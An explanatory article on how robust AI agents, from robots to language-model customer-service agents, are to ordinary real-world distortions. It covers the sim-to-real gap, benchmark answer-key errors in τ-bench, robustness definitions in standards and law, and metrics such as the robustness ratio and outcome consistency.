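# Robustness of AI agents to ordinary real-world distortions, and the sim-to-real gap

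## Background: AI agents, test environments and real use

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps, observing the result of each action before it acts again. Some agents are robots or driverless cars. Many newer ones are software agents, in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) operates other programs to do a task, such as rebooking a flight or settling a customer's complaint. Developers usually train and test agents in artificial environments first, because mistakes there do little harm. An agent that does well in such an environment often does worse in real use, where customers write carelessly, programs fail and circumstances change partway through a task. Engineers call this drop in performance, measured the same way in both settings, the sim-to-real gap. An agent is robust if everyday problems like these reduce its performance only slightly.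 These problems do not include deliberate attempts to make an agent fail, which are a separate subject.

### How a software agent works

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her headphones arrived broken and she wants her money back. The shop's agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a text containing the shop's rules, the customer's message and a description of each tool, which is a program or service the agent can call. This agent has tools for looking up customers, showing orders and paying refunds. The model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The program recognises the format, runs the tool and appends the response to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes the next step.

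To handle the refund, the agent might ask for an email address, look up the customer, and find and open two recent orders. One is for headphones, which she bought for $89 by credit card and received six days ago. The shop's rules allow refunds to the original card within 30 days, once the customer has confirmed, so the agent states the amount and asks her to confirm. When she agrees, it calls the refund tool and reads a response confirming the payment. It then tells her to expect the money, and the loop ends.

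Each step builds on the text from earlier steps. If the order tool had timed out and the model had taken the error message to mean that no order existed, the rest of the conversation would have been based on that mistake. Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes finishes about 82% of its tasks. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60%.

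An agent's mistakes matter far more in actions that change something, such as paying a refund, than in actions that only fetch information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared agents' runs on simulated customer-service tasks with successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which depends largely on the final contents of a database that lookups don't change. But a real shop would also care more about state-changing mistakes, because a refund to the wrong card loses money while a needless lookup only wastes a second.

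### Policies and Markov decision processes

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. (To avoid confusion, the shop's refund policy is called "the shop's rules" here.) In the refund agent, the policy is the language model together with its instructions. In a robot, it is often a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

The standard model of the situation an agent faces is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as M = (S, A, T, R, γ):

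- S is the set of states, the situations that can occur. In one state the order has arrived, nobody has paid a refund and the customer is waiting for an answer.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent, such as asking a question or calling the refund tool.
- T gives the transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Calling the refund tool might lead with probability 0.99 to a state in which the customer has her money, and with probability 0.01 to one in which the payment service timed out and nothing changed.
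- R is the reward, a number that scores each step: say, 1 for completing the correct refund and 0 for everything else.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of the same reward now.

A policy π is then a mapping from states to actions, π: S → A, and its quality is the total discounted reward it can expect:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

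Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most of the robotics work in this field, adjusts π to increase J. The sim-to-real problem arises because J depends on T and R as well as on π, so a policy that achieves the highest possible J with one set of transition probabilities can do badly with another.

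An agent rarely sees the full state. A robot has a camera image, and the refund agent has the customer's words and a few tool responses. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) therefore uses a partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and a rule for how states produce them. The policy then acts on a belief about the state, which the agent updates from its past actions and observations. For a language-model agent, the growing text of the conversation serves roughly as this belief.

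### Simulators, and one widely used test

A simulator is an artificial environment used in place of the real one for training or testing. In robotics, it is a physics program that takes the robot's position and a motor command, then calculates where the robot will be a fraction of a second later and what its sensors would register. Simulated trials are cheap and nobody gets hurt. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that they can also run faster than real time, with thousands of simulated robots in parallel, and that an experimenter can repeat a trial exactly, which is impossible with hardware.

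A simulator for software agents typically contains a database of invented customers and orders, mock tools that read and change it, and often a second language model, called the user simulator, that plays the customer. It does not need to model physics. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks in such an environment with a rule for scoring them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by its request, its starting state, the available tools and the expected outcome. The developer of the refund agent can reset the database after every attempt, and no real money is lost when the agent pays a wrong refund.

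The best-known benchmark of this type is τ-bench (τ is the Greek letter tau), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. In *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of the current version, Sierra calls it the de facto standard among researchers, model builders and businesses. The original has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a script the agent cannot see. The agent gets the company's rules and a set of tools, and talks with the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In the refund example, the order would have to show a refund of $89 to the right card, with nothing else altered. Some tasks also require the agent's reply to contain a particular fact, such as a price, but politeness does not affect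 the score.

Some of the answers that τ-bench treats as correct are wrong. Cuadron and colleagues checked every task by hand and found errors such as a shop task whose answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. They estimated that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 shop scripts too vague. Some have the customer pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file, and only one counts as correct. After they corrected the errors and made the scripts more specific, GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 51.3% to 72.1%.

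Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks also lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems in grading or wording, and Princeton maintains a cleaner set of the remaining 26. For τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review one model's runs on 112 shop tasks. The experts disagreed with 11 official verdicts, judging that the grader had marked eight successes as failures and three failures as successes. In one of the three, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed her to a human colleague without calling the return tool. The database did not change, and the grader counted the task as solved. Sierra has since added outside corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks, so scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

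These errors affect measurements of robustness as well as rankings. Suppose wrong answer keys make 30% of tasks impossible to pass, and an everyday disturbance makes an otherwise perfect agent fail one task in ten. Its score falls from 70% to 63%, a loss of seven points, whereas a benchmark with correct answer keys would show a loss of ten. Vague scripts make scores fluctuate between runs, which can hide a small effect completely.

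### Distribution shift

Even an error-free simulator would cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose the shop tested its refund agent on buyers who write in full sentences and quote an order number. In January, half the messages come from people returning presents, who have no order number and whose names are not in the database. The right response to each message is the same as before, but the mix of messages has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If x is the input and y is the right response, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same.

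Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. The same message about a three-week-old order now has a different correct answer, so p(y | x) has changed, which statisticians call concept shift. Training on a wider range of customers can help with the January messages, but it won't help with the new deadline unless the agent also learns to check the current rules instead of relying on what was usually right before.

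Robots have the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a mismatch that arises when training does not cover the starting positions, objects and tasks a robot meets in use. It adds that feedback between action and observation amplifies any kind of mismatch. A walking robot that misplaces a foot slightly ends up in a posture that was rare in training, so its next step is likely to be worse. Similarly, the refund agent that opens the wrong order has another customer's purchase in its text from then on. Agents therefore cause some of their own distribution shift, unlike a system that answers a single question and stops.

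### How robotics met the problem first

Roboticists were arguing about the gap between simulation and reality in the early 1990s. Some worked on evolutionary robotics, in which a program generates many candidate controllers, tests each one, and breeds new candidates from the best. According to *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), a single run typically takes hundreds of thousands of tests. At one minute each, 200,000 tests on a real robot would take about 139 days of continuous running, and the robot would probably break before they were finished. Simulation was the obvious alternative, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors are so hard to simulate.

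Early results were better than that, though uneven. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reviewed several attempts to move controllers from simulation to hardware. One team evolved controllers on a crude computer model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Another team's controllers transferred badly to a small wheeled robot called Khepera, but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself. A third group, using a simulator from the robot's manufacturer, saw nearly the same behaviour in simulation and on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues then evolved their own controllers for Khepera and got very good agreement when the simulated sensors and motors were about as noisy as the real ones. That result is a precursor of domain randomization, which trains a policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. They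 cautioned that Khepera, which was under six centimetres across and had very accurate motors, was probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

The reasons for training in simulation have hardly changed since. Da and colleagues cite the shortage of real-world data and the unacceptable consequences of harmful actions. The failures have persisted too. The same paper reports that walking policies learned in simulators often fail in real use, and that traffic-light policies perform poorly in real traffic. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and that relying on those errors can be dangerous on a real machine. But transfer can also work very well. Drone-racing policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions on real courses.

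Outside robotics, Alderson and Doyle (2010) wrote in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that engineers with modern simulation and prototyping tools can easily "demonstrate almost anything", as long as they make the conditions ideal enough. David Woods, a safety researcher, later named this observation "Doyle's catch". Alderson and Doyle were writing about infrastructure networks and living organisms, and they argued from engineering experience rather than from an experiment. They reasoned that making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its parts and surroundings vary. On that view, building a refund agent that can serve one clear-spoken customer with working tools is the easy part, and most of the work is in handling duplicate accounts, payments that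 went through although the tool reported an error, and customers who change their minds after saying yes.

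## What robustness means, and what it does not

Engineers disagree about how much variation a robust system should withstand, how to measure the loss of performance, and whether deliberate attacks count.

### Definitions in standards and law

A joint report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". A note adds that the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but that the definition also covers hardware failure. A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, uses almost the same wording. The version quoted by arc42, a website on software quality, describes a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of functional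 correctness under any circumstances". A note there explains that software engineers usually mean speed by "performance", while AI researchers mean how well a system does its task.

No system meets either definition literally. For example, the refund agent from the shop example can't pay anyone during a power cut. ISO/IEC expect less in practice, because their procedure begins with evaluators deciding which properties they care about and how robust the system needs to be.

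Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that testing for robustness requires deciding which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). They compare a video filter that protects children with a video system that detects thieves in a shop. The filter should keep harmful videos out even if it blocks some good ones, whereas the shop may accept false alarms as long as its system catches most thieves. The owner of the refund agent might similarly insist that wrong payments stay near zero when a tool fails, and accept that more customers end up talking to staff.

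Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems only. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. A careless customer and a payment service that times out would both fit. Paragraph 5 separately covers attacks, in which unauthorised outsiders try to exploit a system's weaknesses. *Recital 75*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds unexpected situations to the list of problems and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when something is wrong. The Act therefore treats a safe stop as one way of being robust, but a benchmark that only checks whether a refund went through would count it as a failure.

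"As resilient as possible" sets no threshold, and the duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and employment. For AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Its preamble lists delays in technical standards as one reason for the changes. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

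For agents, a workable definition has to be narrower than "any circumstances". Robustness can mean how little an agent's performance falls under non-malicious distortions that leave the task solvable. A distortion here is any departure from clean test conditions. This definition includes the typo and the timeout but excludes the power cut, because no agent could complete the refund in that case.

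### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness as one part of reliability. They surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and found four concerns that kept recurring:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. A refund agent that pays on three of five identical attempts is inconsistent.
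- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions depart from normal. An agent that understands "refund" but not "money back" lacks it.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, which they use in a narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results. Paying a stranger's card is worse than asking the customer to call back.

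An agent can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another. For example, an agent that fails the same tasks every time, with or without typos, but claims to have succeeded would be consistent and robust but not predictable. Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score and report safety separately, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

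They use "reliability" more loosely than classical engineering does, where it means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that this definition does not yet suit agents, because nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will get. There is also no agreement on what counts as failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. They present their measures as a practical start rather than a new definition.

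### Accuracy, resilience, generalization and security

Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right. Robustness concerns how much that share changes under distortion. A weak agent can be very robust, because accuracy that is already near zero can't fall much.

Resilience concerns what happens after the loss. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) studies agents that help operators prevent overloads in an electricity grid. One of its robustness measures is the total reward an agent loses when its measurements are wrong. Its resilience measures are how long performance falls, how long it takes to recover and how far it recovers. Suppose a shop changes its order database on Monday, and two agents both drop from 80% to 50%. By Wednesday one has adapted and is back at 80%, while the other is still at 50%. The two were equally robust,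 but the one that recovered is more resilient. The AI Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" does not separate the two ideas.

Generalization means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Some researchers call this robustness too. Tamponi and colleagues note that in computer vision the word has covered everything from ordinary accuracy on unseen images to resistance against attacks. One way to separate the two ideas is by how they are tested. A test of generalization gives an agent new tasks, while a test of robustness gives it the same task with and without a distortion. The shop's January customers, who are returning presents without an order number, change both the task and the distortion. If the agent's success rate falls that month, the requests may just be harder, and the shop would need matched pairs of messages to find out.

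Security is about people who want the agent to fail, and sources differ on whether robustness includes it. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes adversarial interference in its definition. ISO/IEC 25059 also lists adversarial data among the threats, according to Tamponi and colleagues. The main reason to separate robustness from security is that attackers adapt. When a shop fixes one weakness, a fraudster looks for another, whereas customers don't change their typos to get around the fix. A failure rate measured on ordinary mistakes can therefore stay roughly valid while the customers and tools stay the same, but one measured on last year's attacks may be useless.

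Being robust does not make an agent safe either. Qi and colleagues point out that an agent can competently pursue the wrong objective. If the refund agent has learned to pay anyone who complains, being robust means it will keep doing so despite typos and timeouts.

### Measuring robustness as a ratio

To measure robustness, an experimenter runs an agent on a set of tasks, introduces a distortion on purpose (a perturbation) and runs the tasks again. Rabanser and colleagues divide one success rate by the other:

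R = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

R is 1 if the perturbation doesn't lower the agent's performance and 0 if the agent no longer solves any tasks. The "min" caps R at 1 when an agent does better with the perturbation. They calculate R separately for faulty tools, changes in data formats and reworded instructions, then average the three.

Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks in clean conditions and 60% when customers write carelessly. Agent B goes from 40% to 32%.

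| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Points lost | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 8 | 0.80 |

Agent B is more robust, both by the ratio and by points lost. But out of 100 careless customers, A helps 60 and B only 32, so a shop choosing between them should take A unless B's failures are much less harmful. R is useful for measuring how much a distortion lowers an agent's success rate, but it is a poor way to rank agents unless the two success rates are reported with it.

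R also depends on how strong the perturbation is. In their test of tool failures, Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20% of calls. But in their published pseudocode, the program around the tool automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so with this code the agent would receive an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021). Most models scored near the maximum on this test, perhaps partly because the faults were mild.

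Perturbations can also make R too low. Suppose a simulated outage makes one task in ten impossible. A perfect agent would get an R of 0.90, the same as an agent that failed a tenth of the tasks through its own mistakes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove the impossible tasks or decide in advance what a good agent should do with them, such as report the outage.

R also counts all failures equally. If an agent responds to a timeout by handing the customer to a colleague, its score falls as much as if it had paid the refund twice. The difference appears only in a separate measure of harm.

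### Why a clean run needs repeating

A perturbation can change which tasks an agent solves and still leave R at 1. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten in clean conditions, and tasks 3 to 10 when the data format changes. It scores 80% both times, but the new format may have broken two tasks and, by luck or for some real reason, made two others solvable. A shop whose customers mostly bring tasks 1 and 2 would see the agent fail most of the time.

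Or the format may have had no effect, because agents also give different results when nothing has changed. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed and ran every task five times, but the results still varied. They attribute this to sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which depends on the order of the calculations. That order can change with how busy the server is.

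They measure this variation using outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the agent's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is its average consistency over all tasks.

Two agents can both solve 80% of 100 tasks but differ in consistency. The first always solves the same 80, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If each agent repeats the clean test, the first gets identical results, while the second gets a different result on 32 tasks on average (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 100). If a run with typos differs from a clean run on 32 tasks, that is strong evidence that typos affect the first agent, but it is what we would expect from the second even if typos had no effect.

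The control for a perturbed run is therefore a second clean run, or preferably several. The erratic agent's total score would typically differ by five or six points between two clean runs of 100 tasks, so a five-point drop in a single perturbed run is little evidence that the perturbation had an effect. The problem is worse on small tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, and on a set that small each task is worth almost four points.

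Capping R at 1 also biases it downward. If an agent scores 82% on one run and 78% on another purely by chance, R is 0.95 when the perturbed run has the lower score. When the perturbed run has the higher score, the ratio is 1.05, but the cap reduces it to 1. The average of many such Rs therefore shows a small loss even where none exists. Averaging the success rates before dividing removes most of this bias.

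### When the right answer changes

Stability is useful only if the agent also reacts to the things that matter. An agent that ignored every message and passed every customer to a colleague would be perfectly stable. On a benchmark where a few tasks call for a hand-off, it would even get an R of 1, because typos would not change which tasks it got right.

Tamponi and colleagues reject, as too abstract to use, the common intuition that a model is robust when small changes in its input cause small changes in its output. For agents, the intuition can also be wrong. For example, a shop's rules might allow a refund on an order that arrived 6 days ago but not on one that arrived 36 days ago. The two records differ by one character, but a good agent should approve the first refund and refuse the second.

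A robust agent should reach the same result as before when a change doesn't affect the right answer, as with a misspelt product name. If the change does affect the right answer, as with the shop's shortened refund period, the agent should reach the new result, so one that keeps applying the old deadline is not robust.

Success rates work in both situations as long as the grader uses the new answer. Measures that count changed actions need more care. Tjhay and colleagues count how often their grid agent picks a different action when its measurements are wrong. That is reasonable in their experiment because they alter only what the agent sees, not the simulated grid, so the best action stays the same. But the same count would penalise a refund agent for noticing that an order is 36 days old. A better test would pair each harmless change with a similar-looking one that matters, for instance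 by sending the same misspelt message about a recent order and an old one.

### Hard cases

Typos are usually the simplest distortion. "Hedphones" means headphones. But a typo in an order number can turn it into another customer's, and then the agent should notice that the name doesn't match and ask. The task is still solvable but takes an extra step. A typo that turns "don't cancel" into "do cancel" may leave no sign of the error. Even a careful human would then get it wrong, so the failure should not count against the agent's robustness.

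Experimenters can change the task by accident too. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and told it to preserve all the information. One of their published examples is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions Paris. The rewrite is messier but easier, because the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Their automatic clean-up would not catch this, since it removed only formatting leftovers and rewrites shorter than ten characters. Enough such rewrites would make an agent look more robust than it is.

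Renaming a database field is a fair test of robustness if the field's meaning stays the same. In the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues changed "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. Their program translated renamed inputs in the agent's tool calls back to the original names, so the underlying database never changed. They also converted dates to the American style, which is riskier. The date 2026-03-04 would become 03/04/2026, and an agent without a way to tell which style is in use could reasonably read that as 3 April. If a shop renames "price" to "price_before_tax" because the number now leaves out tax, the agent has to respond to the new meaning as well as find the field.

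Contradictory requests are harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks for both a refund and a replacement in the same message, but the shop's rules allow only one. If she is still in the chat, the agent should ask her which she wants, and a benchmark should count that as correct. If she has gone offline and the agent must decide now, there is no right answer to preserve. Holding the request is still safer than guessing, but that difference belongs under safety and predictability rather than robustness.

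A delivery company's site might still show last year's return address because nobody updated it. No one intends harm, so this is a distortion. The agent can cope if the shop's own rules give the current address, but not if the old page is the only source. A fraudster could publish the same page to steal parcels, and then it would be an attack. The difference lies in how the page came about, so the text alone doesn't settle which it is. The distinction matters for measurement because out-of-date pages appear at whatever rate people forget to update them, whereas fraudulent pages become more common once they start to work.

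The last case is ordinary noise chosen because it does the most damage. An experimenter might try 50 typos on each task and report only the worst result. Any of those typos could come from an honest customer, but searching for the worst one resembles what an attacker does. The search can also make an agent look fragile when it isn't. If each attempt has a 2% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the typo, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Before blaming the typo, the experimenter should run the agent on it several more times. If the agent keeps failing, the weakness is real, but the result applies to the worst typo found and can't be used to estimate how often customers will run into trouble.

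### Average case and worst case

Definitions of robustness therefore allow two readings. Let A(d) be an agent's success rate under distortion d, and P(d) the probability of meeting that distortion in use. The average-case reading asks for a high value of

Σ P(d) A(d),

the success rate a typical mix of distortions would produce. The worst-case reading asks for a high value of

min A(d),

the success rate under the most damaging distortion in some agreed set. "Under any circumstances" sounds like the worst case, while the ratio R, as Rabanser and colleagues use it, is an average over the perturbations in the test.

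Tjhay and colleagues tested both kinds of error. One of their programs imitates ordinary equipment trouble. It occasionally sets a measurement to zero or multiplies it by a random factor, and the error lasts half an hour on average. Another program looks for the most harmful errors. It nudges each measurement slightly to find which direction makes the agent rate its preferred action lower, then shifts the measurements in those directions by up to 10%. A 10% error in one meter may be ordinary, but if 100 meters each erred up or down at random, any particular pattern of directions would occur about once in 10³⁰ tries. The second program therefore measures how well the agent withstands sabotage, and its results are of little use for predicting how the agent would handle faulty meters.

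When nobody intends harm, there is a good case for measuring an agent's average failure rate. A shop that handles 10,000 refund requests a month wants to know how many will go wrong so it can hire enough people to fix them. It can estimate this from the average failure rate on a sample of real messages. Designing for bizarre combinations of distortions that never occur would cost money and might make the agent worse at ordinary work, for instance by having it ask every customer to confirm every detail.

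But averages depend on P(d), which developers often don't know before release and which can change afterwards. Averages also hide poor results for small groups. Suppose 95% of customers write fluently and the agent helps 82% of them, while the other 5% use a translation program and the agent helps 40%. The overall success rate is almost 80%, even though the agent fails most of the people who use the translation program. Some distortions also reach everyone at once. A renamed database field may be only one of twenty perturbations in a test, but when the real database changes, every customer's request depends on the agent handling the new name.

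Measuring the worst case requires no guesses about probabilities, but the result depends entirely on which distortions are in the set. Adding a distortion can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so results from different sets are not comparable. If the set includes everything that could happen, every agent scores zero. The worst case is also hard to establish. ISO/IEC distinguish statistical tests, which check whether a system meets a target on sample data, from formal proofs, which can show that it always stays within certain bounds. They warn that tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee anything, and that proofs usually need approximations because neural networks have so many inputs and parameters. For an agent that reads free text, even listing every possible distortion is infeasible.

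A compromise is to average within groups and look at the worst group. Qi and colleagues call the general aim distributional robustness, and note that training for it can somewhat reduce average performance. The shop could measure success separately for customers who use a translation program, for timeouts and for each planned database change, and require a minimum success rate for each. The shop would not need to know exactly how likely each group is, and one freak typo would not decide the result. Someone still has to choose the groups, though, and a problem that nobody listed will not appear in the results.

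## The sim-to-real gap: its definition and four sources

Problems that nobody listed before release still happen once real customers use an agent. The sim-to-real gap captures their effect, along with that of every other difference between the test and the shop. Da and colleagues define the gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here ψ (psi) is any measure of performance, such as the share of refunds an agent handles correctly. The subscript s stands for the simulator and r for the real environment. If the refund agent gets 80% of cases right in the simulator and 62% in the shop, its gap is 18 percentage points. A negative gap means the agent does better in real use, which can happen when a benchmark is unusually hard.

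The measure has to be the same in the simulator and the real world. That is easy for a racing drone, because a lap time means the same thing on a simulated course and a real one. It is harder for the refund agent, because only the simulator has an answer key for every task. Someone has to judge the shop's real conversations by the simulator's rules.

Aljalbout and colleagues call this drop the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments themselves. A large reality gap can be harmless. A robot that navigates by laser, for example, is unaffected if the simulated floor is the wrong colour. They argue that an exact copy of the real world is impossible to build, but also unnecessary if the policy is robust to the remaining differences.

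Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by which part of the Markov decision process differs between simulator and reality: observation, action, transition or reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four categories to agents that run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as today's language models.

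### Observation

An observation gap exists when the same state looks different to the agent in the simulator and in reality. In a simulator, a robot's program can read the exact position of a cup. A real robot has to estimate that position from camera images, which may be blurred, or from depth cameras, which often return no reading for shiny or transparent surfaces. The robot may then miss the cup even if its arm works perfectly.

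Da and colleagues distinguish missing information from information in an unfamiliar form, and both occur in text. A customer who leaves out her order number gives the refund agent less information than a simulated customer would. A customer who writes "hedphones" gives the agent the same information, but in a form the test may never have included. Liu and colleagues add errors from speech recognition and from software that reads scanned documents.

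### Action

An action gap exists when the agent's actions have different effects in reality than in simulation, or when different actions are available. Real motors and brakes take time to respond, while many simulators apply every command instantly. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a 0.1-second delay, so a policy that learned with instant brakes will stop too late. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for controlling traffic lights, finds that delay is the most severe of the several kinds of gap it compares.

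A software agent acts mostly by calling tools. The simulator might offer one tool named "refund", while the real company has two, one for card payments and one for gift cards, because it bought its systems from different suppliers. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models extra tools with the same name as the right one or a similar function. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, although one of the largest models lost nothing.

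The comparison between motors and look-alike tools is loose. A delay changes what happens after the agent has chosen, whereas a look-alike tool makes the choice harder. A slow API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) is closer to a slow motor. Liu and colleagues list API delays under action but API timeouts under transition. Since a timeout is a delay that exceeds the program's time limit, the line between the two categories is partly arbitrary.

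### Transition

A transition gap exists when the same action in the same state leads to different results in simulation and in reality, or T_s(s′ | s, a) ≠ T_r(s′ | s, a). Friction is the standard example in robotics. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure, that friction varies with speed, and that objects in contact can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators use simpler formulas to save computing time. A grip that lifts a bottle in simulation may therefore let the real bottle slip.

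For the refund agent, the equivalent is a payment service that times out or returns half a record. An agent that has only seen tools work on the first try may treat one error as final. Zhou and colleagues replaced the response to each agent's first tool call with an error message and graded what the agent did next. Accuracy was about 30 points lower than in clean conditions. In almost half of one small model's failures, the model made no second call, often telling the user to try again later.

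### Reward

A reward gap exists when the simulator's objective leaves out something that matters in reality. Suppose a robot earns its reward for putting a cup of coffee within a centimetre of a mark. If the simulator doesn't model liquid, the robot may learn to move so fast that it spills real coffee. Da and colleagues trace such omissions to researchers who design rewards around the simulator they have instead of measuring the real task. Similarly, a refund agent that is rewarded only for correct refunds has no reason to avoid calling a fraud-checking service ten times at 50 cents a call, which costs the shop $5 and keeps the customer waiting.

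The formula can miss this source of the gap. If ψ is the share of cups placed within a centimetre of the mark, the robot might score 95% in both environments. The gap would then be zero, however much coffee the robot spilled. The formula captures the problem only if ψ counts spills, and then the simulator has to model them. *Physical AI* lists this source separately as an "objective gap" and recommends checking simulated successes against physical outcomes.

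To test the reward category, Zhou and colleagues changed tool names and descriptions, including text about cost and response time. Accuracy fell by about 40 points, more than for any other category. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost. But because these tests changed text that the agent reads, the result could equally count as an observation gap, and it doesn't measure how much an incomplete training objective hurts performance.

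### Requests in other languages

Liu and colleagues take their main example from an experiment in *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. In each task, a user makes one request, and the model has to pick one of several tools and fill in its inputs. They had GPT-5 translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text available for training, and speakers of each language checked that the translations kept the meaning. The tools' names, descriptions and expected inputs stayed in English.

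Suppose a user asks in Chinese for a seven-day weather forecast for New York. The models usually chose the right tool, but often entered the city as 纽约, the Chinese for New York. The grader required an exact match with the English answer, so it marked these calls wrong. The table gives the error rates for five of the 13 models.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
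| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Poor comprehension alone does not explain the errors. Igbo produced the fewest errors of the three languages for every model in the table. Luo and colleagues found that models misunderstood Igbo requests more often but rarely copied Igbo words into the tool's inputs. In a further test, errors fell sharply when the request was in Chinese but the words that belonged in the tool's inputs stayed in English. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-70B sometimes did as well as they had in English, or better.

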